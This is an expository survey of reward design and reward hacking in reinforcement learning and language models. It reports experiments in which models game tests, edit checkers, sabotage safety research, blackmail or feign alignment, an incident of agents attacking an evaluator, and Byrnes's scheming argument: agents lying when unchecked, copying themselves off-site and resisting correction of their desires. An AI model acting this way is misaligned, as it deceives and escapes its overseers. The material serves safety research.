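A program can sometimes check an answer directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with tests, formal proofs, factual questions with answers in a database, and games as areas where this is possible. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards typically gives a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. This method has driven much of the recent progress in models that reason at length before they answer. Each check usually takes little compute, but somebody has to supply problems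 with known answers or reliable tests, and many useful tasks have neither.

According to the guide, this method's main advantage is that it uses no learned reward model, so the only remaining failure is an incorrect answer that passes the check. This failure can happen in many ways. For example, if the tests for a squaring function try only 2 and 5, a program that stores the answers 4 and 25 will pass.

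Models can also exploit bugs in the checker. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and structured commands to other software. Training with these bugs produced behaviour that earned high reward but was often incorrect. The paper recommends fuzzing the checker before training, which means feeding it many odd inputs to find its mistakes.

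*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures the damage from faulty checkers more directly than most studies can. A model with four billion parameters trained on deliberately faulty checkers while an exact checker scored every answer in the background. In every repeat of the experiment, training on one overly lenient checker led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward. The model exploited another lenient checker even more.

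A model's earlier training also affects how readily it exploits its tests. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could edit both their solutions and the tests. Some learned to exploit this through reinforcement learning alone, while others did so only after earlier training on examples that included a small amount of cheating.

Many checkers use a language model for part of the checking, which reintroduces the weaknesses of a learned judge. In an experiment reported in *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs, which led the judge to pass them by mistake. Adding a style check stopped this. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites evidence of a "reliability cliff", where agreement with the truth drops sharply once a program can no longer check the answer.

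### Marking answers against a rubric

For open-ended questions in fields such as medicine, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the total weight of the good features present and the bad features avoided, divided by the total weight of the criteria.

Suppose a rubric for a question about a cough gives 5 points for naming the likely cause and 3 for saying when to see a doctor, and subtracts 2 for recommending leftover antibiotics. Totals range from −2 to 8. If they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an answer that names the cause and does nothing else on the list earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A designer can see why the answer got this reward, which is difficult with a reward model trained on comparisons.

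Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well such rewards hold up during training. They trained a model with seven billion parameters on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader. A panel of three leading models checked the results but had no influence on the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly credited, and counted those that all three panel members rejected:

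| Grader used in training | Medical criteria wrongly credited | Science criteria wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% at first, 65% by the end | 63% at first, 75% by the end |
| Strong | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. Between steps 200 and 450, the model lost a quarter of its improvement on a separate medical test. The panel can make mistakes, but it agreed with human graders about as well as they agree with one another.

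Most of the graders' mistakes were of three kinds, in roughly equal numbers: giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, crediting claims that the answer only implied, and accepting something related in place of what the criterion required. The strong grader made far fewer mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. It costs much more to run, which is partly why weak graders remain common.

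A better grader can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of rubrics written by language models that left out something essential, so poor answers earned full reward.

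*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a simple defence, which is to ignore a random selection of a rubric's criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is dropped. Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best, but the method can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

### Rewarding steps or only outcomes

An outcome reward gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess the same score if both end in the right answer. Wang and colleagues argue that this can encourage a model to guess and then invent the reasoning. Outcome rewards can also stop being informative. A common training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from them if all are correct or all are incorrect. In the experiments in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the model learned little from outcome-only rewards after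 a few steps of training.

A process reward scores each step of an answer, so the model gets some credit for a good start and can learn where it went wrong. Developers use it mainly for long chains of reasoning. The scores are hard to obtain because human labels for every step are expensive and labels from a language model reflect its biases.

Steps also depend on one another. Suppose a model calculates 7 × 8 as 54 and then adds 6 to get 60. The addition is correct, but the answer is wrong. Pan and colleagues explain that a reward model that judges each step separately may score the later steps highly even though the first was a mistake. Newer versions take the earlier steps into account when scoring each step.

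The total reward across steps also matters, as it did in Hungry Thirsty. If each correct step earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1, a model can earn more by adding 20 trivial steps than by solving the problem. A designer can avoid this by rewarding changes in the estimated chance of success. Without discounting, those changes add up to the final estimate minus the initial one, as with a shaping bonus, so padding adds nothing unless it raises the estimate.

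### What a model learns besides the task

Companies now put a lot of work into choosing rewards for language models, mostly by trying to score answers more accurately with better graders, more comparisons or stricter tests. Researchers have given less attention to which goals a model learns from training on those scores, but some recent experiments address this directly.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to reward hack in coding environments from the company's production training (described in *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny, 2026). The environments had known weaknesses, and the models received hints about how to exploit them. Models that learned to exploit them also began to misbehave in other situations. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers'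 aims.

The most reliable remedy in that study was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The models still hacked the reward, but the misbehaviour did not spread to other situations.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and described the possible hacks in the prompt. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so nearly every time. The researchers then put the models in situations where they could, for example, blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models trained without inoculation behaved worse than before, while inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

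The tests rewarded the same hacks in both conditions, so the reward function alone did not determine what the models learned. The timing of the explanation also matters. When Jose and Stastny instead trained a model beforehand on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, its answers expressed approval of hacking, but it became even more misaligned after learning to hack.

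These experiments made hacking unusually easy to learn, so they do not show how often ordinary training has this effect. It is also less certain that inoculation prompting works than that the effect is real. Jose and Stastny cite another replication attempt, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) presents a measure of how far a model has internalised the proxy reward. In its coding experiments, this measure began to rise about 45 training steps before the wider misbehaviour did, so it may provide an early warning.

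In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding the evaluation's scorer, not by stealing answers. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) suggests that rewards that work against a model's principles could be one factor behind such incidents.

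Khursheed and colleagues taught a 20-billion-parameter model a short constitution, which included a rule never to game an evaluation, and then trained it in coding environments that rewarded doing so. In a model that had not been taught the constitution, the rate of hacking on one set of new coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models that had learned the constitution also learned to hack, and adding a reward for following it did not reduce the hacking.

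In another experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests in disguised form. The constitution slowed the change, but after 120 steps the models with it gave harmful answers nearly as often as the model without it. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with the constitution reasoned that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the model without it. On written tasks unlike the coding environments, models with the constitution still gamed the scoring less often than the original model did.

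## Testing a reward function for errors and exploits

A well-known case of reward hacking comes from the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*. The aim is to finish the course quickly, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that researchers trained an agent on these points, assuming that a high score would reflect a good race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% higher than human players.

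DeepMind (2020) uses the boat as an example of a shaping reward that changed the best policy. But according to OpenAI, the targets were part of the game's own scoring, so the researchers took the faulty reward function from the game.

Designers usually fix a reward function by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it, edit the reward function and repeat. This can catch obvious exploits like the boat's, which anyone would notice after watching for a minute. But each round requires a training run, and watching an agent reveals only the exploits that this agent found. A more capable agent may find others.

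### A definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J be a policy's expected return. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

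The definition covers every pair of policies, not just the best policies, because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through or stop at. Skalse and colleagues mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot that researchers had studied widely before better optimisation produced a cartwheeling gait. The new gait outperformed earlier ones by so much that it broke the simulator.

The main example in "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1.

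Ignoring differences between rooms can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives a higher return for cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) than for cleaning the kitchen alone. Roughly, a designer can leave details out if together they matter no more than any single detail that stays in.

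Knowing whether a proxy is hackable is not enough to predict whether the result will be good. The robot rewarded for the attic and bedroom has an unhackable proxy but no reason to clean the kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is hackable, but a robot with enough time will still clean the whole house, which is also best for an owner who values the kitchen at 3. The flaw matters only if the robot has to choose between rooms.

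### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

The attic-and-bedroom proxy becomes hackable once the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. Suppose the robot cleans each room 50% of the time, then changes to cleaning the attic 60% of the time and the kitchen 30%. The proxy return rises by 0.1, while the true return falls by 0.1 (0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1).

A similar adjustment works for almost any pair of reward functions. The robot's return is the sum of the room rewards, each multiplied by the probability of cleaning that room. If the probabilities change by d₁, d₂ and d₃, the return under rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ changes by

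r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + r₃d₃.

Some set of small changes makes this sum positive for the proxy and negative for the true reward, unless the two reward functions value the rooms in the same proportions or one gives zero for every room. In longer tasks, the discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state replaces these probabilities.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including those that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The result still holds when the designer considers only policies that score well on the proxy.

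However, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in this theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. For example, suppose the robot can enter only the attic, and can clean it never, half the time or always. Any reward function then ranks these three policies in one order, in the reverse order, or all equal, so no useful proxy can rank them differently from the true reward.

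The theorem for finite lists of policies guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists. To check whether a given proxy is unhackable, a designer would need to know the true reward. The theorem also applies poorly to modern agents, because a neural network can usually adjust its action probabilities by tiny amounts.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards may be better as aids to training than as specifications to optimise. They acknowledge that their strict definition weakens this conclusion, because a proxy that counts as hackable may be safe in practice if training never reaches the policies that exploit it. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and found that training on them led to reward hacking in five.

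A correct reward function can also lead to bad behaviour if the agent learns in an inaccurate simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this problem in the same way as reward hacking, but with two models of the environment instead of two reward functions. For example, a driving simulator that underestimates stopping distances could give driving fast a higher return than driving slowly, when its real return would be lower. The conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward on a finite list of policies do not guarantee a safe simulator. However, the paper derives a planning horizon within which no such reversal in the ranking of policies exceeds a chosen size.

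### Comparing reward functions without training an agent

Researchers who know the true reward can measure how far a proxy reward is from it. Gleave and colleagues proposed one measure, EPIC, in 2021, and *STARC* (2023) presents a general framework for such measures. These measures first remove differences that do not affect behaviour, such as potential-based shaping and the overall scale of the rewards, and then compare what remains.

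The cleaning robot gives a simple version. Treat each set of room rewards as an arrow in three dimensions, scale both arrows to length 1, and measure the distance between their tips:

| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Hackable if the robot doesn't use chance? | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | 0.61 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | 0.92 |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | 0.43 |

The pair of reward functions with the smallest STARC distance is hackable. A pair is hackable if the true return can fall at all while the proxy return rises. A STARC distance limits how far the true return can fall, which is often more useful to know.

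These measures help researchers test methods for learning rewards on problems where they already have the answer. A designer with a new task has no true reward to compare with. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, therefore compare the reward function with a person's ranking of example runs. They call their measure the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. When neither ranking has ties, it is

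(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

The score runs from −1, when the reward function and a person rank the options in opposite orders, to 1, when their rankings are identical. Muslimani and colleagues apply it to Knox's example of a car, where a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. A fourth option, a gamble that ends in a crash one time in ten, has an average return of 4. These four options make six pairs. The reward function and the person agree on five, but the person would rather stay parked than take the gamble. Subtracting the one disagreement from the five agreements and dividing by the number of pairs gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

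If the designer changes the return for a crash to −100, the gamble's expected return falls to −1 and the score rises to 1. But driving still has a higher expected return than staying parked when one trip in twelve ends in a crash, a risk that few people would accept. The score is perfect only because the test did not include that gamble, so a designer needs to choose the examples carefully.

Muslimani and colleagues recommend using examples that differ widely, such as runs by agents partly trained on different reward functions. In Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld with food and water, scores from 12 runs closely matched scores from 1,200. All the runs should start from the same state or the same mix of states, because otherwise potential-based shaping can change the score. In the five-cell corridor, the direct walk has a return of 0.729 from cell 0 and 0.81 from cell 1. Shaping with a potential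 of 0.5 times the cell number lowers the return from cell 1 to 0.31 but leaves the return from cell 0 unchanged, which reverses their order.

To test whether the score helps designers, Muslimani and colleagues ran a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. Each participant saw a ranking, supposedly by an expert, of 12 runs of Hungry Thirsty and repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions. The researchers had trained agents on every reward function with three algorithms and many settings, so they knew which choice led to better behaviour.

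| Information given | Better reward function chosen |
|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% |
| Reward functions and agreement scores | 93% |
| Reward functions, scores and a plot of the rankings | 95% |

Without the score, more than half the participants did no better than chance. The score also lowered participants' average workload rating from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale. These are large effects for a small study, but the conditions were favourable. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it contained no human mistakes, and participants only had to choose a reward function, not write one. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) examines whether the score helps people tune a reward by hand, and adapts it into an objective for learning a reward from human preferences.

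### When a small error leads to bad behaviour

Developers usually test a reward model learned from data by measuring its error on examples that they held back from training. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) show that this error can be low even when an agent trained on the model behaves badly. The agent learns to do whatever the model scores highly, which may be something that is rare in both the training data and the held-back examples, since they come from the same source.

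Suppose a delivery robot can take the pavement, which is worth 1, or cross a building site, which is worth −10. The data come from a careful robot that crossed the site once in 1,000 trips. The reward model scores the pavement correctly but gives the site 2 instead of −10. Its average error on the data is 0.001 × 12 = 0.012, which looks very good. But a robot trained to maximise the model's score will cross the site on every trip.

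A low enough error rules this out. If every route makes up at least a share p of the data, and the average error is ε, then the error on any one route is at most ε/p. The robot can therefore lose at most 2ε/p by trusting the model. With p at 0.001, an error of 0.012 allows a loss of up to 24, which is too high to be a useful guarantee here. An error of 0.0001 would limit the loss to 0.2. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that a sufficiently low error guarantees good behaviour, but that for any fixed error there are plausible sets of data under which the agent can still do badly.

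They also show that a penalty for departing from an earlier policy does not remove the problem. The trained robot crosses the site on only 0.3% of trips with the penalty used for language models, a weight β of 1 and the careful robot as the starting point. If the reward model gave the site 10 instead of 2, the model's average error would still be only 0.02, but the robot would cross the site on 89% of trips.

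*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a gridworld where an agent should water tomatoes. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The reward model learned from comparisons between pairs of runs, and in many pairs the better run visited more tomato squares. After 1,800 comparisons, the model rewarded every step into a tomato square, so the agent stayed on one tomato and never watered the rest. This rule fitted comparisons between ordinary runs but failed once an agent optimised it.

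### Repairing a reward with targeted comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a way to automate the cycle of training, watching and editing. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the designer's reward function and learns a correction g to add to it:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g.

It also needs a reference policy, such as an earlier controller or an imitation of a few human demonstrations. Each round has three steps:

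1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Ask a judge to compare its runs with runs of the reference policy.
3. Fit the correction to all the comparisons so far, and start again.

The fitting rule leaves the reward unchanged where the original proxy already ranked a pair of runs correctly. Where the proxy was wrong, the rule is designed to lower the reward for the worse run rather than raise it for the better one, because designers' mistakes often give bad behaviour too much reward.

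Suppose a robot can take four routes:

| Route | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C (reference policy) | 2 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 9 |

The first agent takes route A, and the judge prefers C. Lowering A's reward below 2 sends the next agent to D, the best route. Raising C's reward above 10 would also satisfy the judge, but the agent would then take C instead of D. With 100 routes and comparisons between random pairs, it would take 50 comparisons on average to get one that included A.

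The method can also stop too early. If B were really worth 12, the agent would still move from A to D. The judge would rank D above C, as the proxy already does, so nothing would prompt another correction and the agent would never try B.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with reward functions known to cause hacking:

| Task | What the agent did under the faulty reward | Comparisons per round |
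|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Kept strict lockdowns even when infections were low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Cut costs at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Blocked a slip road to keep the average speed high | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Stayed at a sprinkler that made dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards led to much better behaviour in three of the tasks than any of the alternatives, which included learning a reward from scratch and correcting the proxy without the new fitting rule. In the traffic task, repair only matched learning from scratch. When the researchers repeated the experiments with more random starting points, no alternative did significantly better than repair on any task after the comparisons began.

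A faulty reward function is still worth keeping if it contains some information about the goal. In the tomato task, repairing a random reward function did not lead to near-optimal behaviour. Using a random reference policy, however, worked about as well as using a sensible one.

The main weakness is the number of comparisons required. Two rounds of the pandemic task need 12,482, which the researchers could supply only by simulating the judge from the true reward, with some random error added to its answers. In the tomato task, doubling this noise made the results worse. A pair that the judge had ranked correctly 90% of the time was then ranked correctly only 75% of the time. Real experts may also make consistent mistakes, which the simulation did not include.

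### Checks before, during and after training

A fault wastes the least work if the designer finds it before training. The designer can go through the manual checks that Knox and colleagues used on driving rewards, then collect a dozen varied runs and check whether their returns rank them as a person would. Some of the runs should be deliberate attempts to cheat. For *CoastRunners*, the designer would compare the points for finishing the race with the points for circling the best group of targets. Such a test can't catch a trick that nobody thinks of, and a reward function that ranks a dozen runs correctly may still misrank the strange ones that a trained agent produces.

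During training, the designer should track both the reward and a separate measure of success, such as how often the boat finishes. Skalse and colleagues point out that the true return can rise with the proxy for a while and then collapse suddenly, so it helps to measure often and save copies of the agent. If the reward rises while the other measure falls, the designer can go back to an earlier copy and fix the reward function. This fails if both measures have the same flaw. For example, counting watered tomatoes with a camera would not expose the sprinkler trick.

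A finished agent needs testing in situations that differ from its training. People should watch whole runs and compare them with runs of a trusted policy. If anyone plans to reuse the reward function, the designer should also train new agents on it, and for longer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that their repaired insulin reward worked for new agents but led to worse treatment when training ran well past its original length. Even thorough tests can miss rare situations, and they are much less informative if the agent can recognise tests and behave well only during them.

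## Rewards for agents that could deceive their trainers

An agent that recognises tests could behave well during them and badly the rest of the time. Byrnes argues that nearly every reward function in use today would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do this. He first made the argument in *Self-dialogue*, a post from February 2025, and shortened it that July in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*. His argument is mainly about a future kind of AI that learns as he thinks the brain does, by combining reinforcement learning with a model of the world that it uses to plan.

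### A penalty for getting caught

Byrnes's argument is about behaviourist reward functions, which depend on what the agent visibly does and causes, not on what it is thinking. They are named after behaviourism, a school of psychology that studied outward behaviour and rejected talk of thoughts and feelings. The score in a video game is a behaviourist reward, and so is the output of a reward model trained on human comparisons, because the model scores only the finished answer. Curiosity bonuses are among the few exceptions.

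Suppose a designer wants to subtract 10 from the reward whenever the agent lies. The program can do this only when something reveals the lie, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. For example, an agent might have to report whether it completed a task. When it has failed, an honest report earns 0, while a false one earns 1 if nobody checks and −10 if somebody does. If people check 80% of the failures, and the agent can tell which ones, the average rewards are as follows:

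| Policy | Average reward per failed task |
|---|---|
| Always report honestly | 0 |
| Always claim success | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7.8 |
| Claim success only when nobody will check | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |

A larger penalty does not affect the agent that lies selectively, because it never incurs the penalty. Checking 99% of failures would reduce the agent's advantage to 0.01 per task but not remove it.

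Byrnes builds his argument from this problem in four steps:

1. Nobody can detect every broken rule, so training sometimes rewards the agent for breaking one. It rewards "follow the rules" inconsistently and "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" consistently.
2. A capable agent can learn the exception. Game-playing programs already learn that touching a ghost in *Pac-Man* is bad except when the ghost is blue.
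3. The agent comes to like undetected rule-breaking in general, including kinds it has never tried. Byrnes compares it to a child who enjoys being high up on a climbing frame and then wants to go to space.
4. One kind of rule-breaking would help with almost any aim. If the agent secretly put a copy of itself on the internet, the copy could buy computing power, pay people to write a scientific paper, or blackmail the staff who control the reward.

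Byrnes calls the result scheming, which means that the agent pretends to be cooperative while looking for chances to escape control or do something extremely harmful. An agent that never finds such a chance still counts as a schemer. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the policy with the highest reward.

Developers could set traps that look like chances to misbehave, and punish the agent for taking them. Byrnes doubts that this would change what the agent wants. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes, but still leaves when a riot kills the guards and opens the front door. The punishments taught the prisoner which attempts fail without convincing him that freedom is bad. Byrnes recommends using traps to check an agent, but not as the main way to make it safe.

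### When watching and editing stops working

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025), Byrnes argues that the usual cycle of training, watching and editing will work until agents become good enough at planning, and then fail suddenly. An agent that expects its programmers to shut it down for certain behaviour can plan around the shutdown, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It can hide the behaviour or copy itself somewhere the programmers cannot reach.

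An agent might try and fail to hide something before it became good enough to succeed. Byrnes fears that developers would train away whatever they noticed and think they had solved the problem. He expects them to remove obvious lying from language models, because they can easily detect and penalise it, but he worries about lies that leave no visible sign.

In comments on Byrnes's July post, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed several steps of the argument. Byrnes had argued that AI assistants could not solve the problem because they would miss some misbehaviour. Shah replied that the assistants need only be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. The reporting example supports him. If people check only 10% of failures but the agent cannot tell which, always claiming success earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 per failure,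 so the agent does best by reporting honestly.

Byrnes answered that his claim is about what the agent would want to do if it were sure of getting away with it, not whether it will ever be sure. An agent in the example could report honestly for years and still lie on the first task it knew nobody would check, so random checks can control an agent without making it honest. How much this matters depends on whether the agent ever gets such an opportunity, and Byrnes expects very capable agents to recognise real opportunities.

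Shah also pointed out that training rewards an agent for results over a limited period. Seizing power should appeal to the agent only if it increases its reward within that period, which is currently short. A method called MONA deliberately relies on such a limit. The agent pursues only short-term rewards, and overseers approve steps they think will be useful later. Byrnes replies that an agent that plans with a model of the world can plan much further ahead than the period covered by its training, as his ten-year-old does with a 30-year career plan. He rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make agents too weak at long-term planning. Shah thought such arguments justified saying that scheming might happen, but not that it was inevitable.

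### Silver and Sutton's measured rewards

The most prominent recent proposal for rewarding powerful agents is in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), by David Silver, who helped create AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis. They predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience instead of from human data.

Silver and Sutton want rewards based on measured consequences, such as heart rate, exam results, profit or carbon dioxide levels, rather than on an expert's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its results. An expert who only reads a cake recipe may reject a good idea because it looks strange, whereas someone who eats the cake can report whether it tastes good. An agent that learns from the expert's judgements cannot discover anything the expert fails to appreciate.

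No single measurement could serve every user, so they suggest that a neural network choose and combine measurements to suit each goal. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might be an exam result. The agent learns from these measurements, which are plentiful. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and a small amount of this feedback adjusts which measurements the network uses.

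The proposal's main strength is that the first version of the reward doesn't have to be right. Suppose the fitness reward gives too much weight to steps, and the user develops sore knees. The user complains, the network reduces the weight on steps, and the agent changes its advice. People similarly correct the targets they set for one another when they see someone gaming them. Silver and Sutton suggest that if an agent made too many paperclips, its reward could be changed in response to people's concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that real-world experiments take time, which may slow any rapid self-improvement. They also acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene with such agents, that more safety research is needed, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

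Byrnes replies that a sufficiently capable agent could exploit all these measurements. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase sleep, or bribe the Spanish examiner. User feedback doesn't solve this, because the agent could force the user to give good feedback. Improving how the network chooses among combinations of 100 measurements will not help if every combination rewards something dangerous.

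On a DeepMind podcast, Silver said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would adapt when people showed distress. He did not claim to have the answers and said an enormous amount of research remained. Byrnes responds that nobody has written code for a reward function that would give an agent that goal. Sutton asked in a talk whether people fear AI because of the AI systems themselves, which do not exist yet, or because they are suspicious of outsiders. Byrnes notes that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* also makes predictions about agents that do not exist yet.

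User feedback could plausibly correct mistakes that cause visible harm gradually, as with the sore knees. It is much less effective against an agent that can hide the harm or control the feedback. Byrnes supports his claim that every combination is dangerous with examples but does not prove it. The examples assume an agent that can coerce people and has no other motive against doing so.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed a related design in 2022. Its fixed "intrinsic cost" module computes how uncomfortable the machine's situation is, and a trainable critic predicts this cost. Byrnes objected that LeCun had not solved the alignment problem either.

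### Why a correct reward may not be enough

An agent that plans ahead evaluates its plans with its value function, which may be wrong about anything the agent has never tried. This is how goal misgeneralisation arises in such agents, even when the reward function is perfect.

Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward for collecting parcels and a penalty of 100 for leaving the building. The doors were always locked during training, so the robot has never received the penalty. One day a door is open, and the robot sees more parcels outside than inside. Its value function assigns 5 to going out and 3 to staying in, so it leaves. It then receives the penalty, which corrects the estimate.

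Someone can fetch the robot, which will learn from the mistake. But Byrnes points out that correction would come too late for some plans. If an agent copies itself to computers outside the laboratory or edits its own reward function, the designer may no longer be able to correct it.

His example of people who refuse an addictive drug shows that such a mismatch can also last. They never try the drug, so they never revise their low rating of it. Most people would approve of this choice, but the designer of a reward function would see an agent that has avoided the experience that would have brought its desires into line with the reward.

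In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. It is useful if the agent already has good aims and wants to protect them, and harmful if the agent has bad aims and avoids correction. Agents with long-term goals often have a reason to resist changes to their desires. Someone leading a campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because the campaign would suffer. Byrnes considers this a strong tendency but not a certainty, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they grow older.

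### Fitting desires to the reward

Learning usually brings an agent's desires closer to its reward function, including any mistakes in it. Byrnes describes a trade-off between desires that fit the reward function too closely and desires that fit it too loosely. An agent whose desires fit too closely will exploit the mistakes. If the reward includes people's approval, for example, the agent will value approval that it gets through threats. In Byrnes's account, reward hacking happens when further learning makes the agent's desires worse, and goal misgeneralisation happens when the agent has not learned enough to correct them.

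A designer could try to avoid reward hacking by freezing the agent's desires at some point while letting it keep learning facts. This works only if the agent has acquired the right desires by then. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), a later post by Byrnes, argues that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because other people's immediate reactions depend on how honest the agent seems. Freezing the agent's desires early could therefore preserve a desire to seem honest rather than a desire to be honest.

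Byrnes doubts that favouring simple explanations, as statisticians often do to prevent overfitting, would help make an agent honest. The agent has to keep track of what people believe whether it aims to avoid misleading them or only to avoid getting caught misleading them, so honesty isn't obviously the simpler aim.

Even a good desire may guide an agent less well as the world changes. Suppose an agent's desires become fixed once it wants to be helpful, and it then meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist. Persuading him to give up his faith might make him happier but would go against what he now wants, so it is helpful in one sense and not in another. A person could consult their own feelings, but an agent without similar feelings might choose almost at random, and new technology would keep producing stranger cases.

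Researchers disagree about how serious such mistakes would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect a good future that falls short of what was possible. Byrnes leans towards the more pessimistic view but admits he has no crisp argument for it. He suggests allowing some desires to change and not others, depending on the situation, but has not worked out how to do this.

### Wanting results and wanting to act well

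Byrnes also distinguishes desires about future outcomes from desires to act in a certain way. An agent with a desire about an outcome, such as people ending up in control of the world, could seize power now and hand it back later. If it instead wanted people to remain in control throughout, it would find that plan unacceptable.

The same issue arises when an agent answers questions. Byrnes imagines asking a powerful AI how to make later AI systems safe. If the AI wants to please people soon after it answers, it will try to be convincing, whether or not it is right. If it wants to please them in the long run, it has a reason to take control and change what pleases them. Byrnes would prefer an agent that takes pride in being honest and working out what is true.

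Byrnes thinks useful agents also need some desires about the future, and he worries that these could gradually override their other desires. An agent that wants everyone to feel blissful and also wants to follow social norms might slowly change the norms until they permit putting everyone on heroin. But an agent with foresight that cared about norms might notice this and object. Byrnes concludes that the problem is not impossible in principle, but that nobody knows how strong each kind of desire should be.

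### Does the agent have to want reward?

One reader of Byrnes's call for a field of reward function design objected that the reward is only one of several things that shape an agent, along with its earlier training, its environment and limits on what it can do. Inoculation prompting supports this objection, because it changed what models learned from hacking the reward without changing the reward itself.

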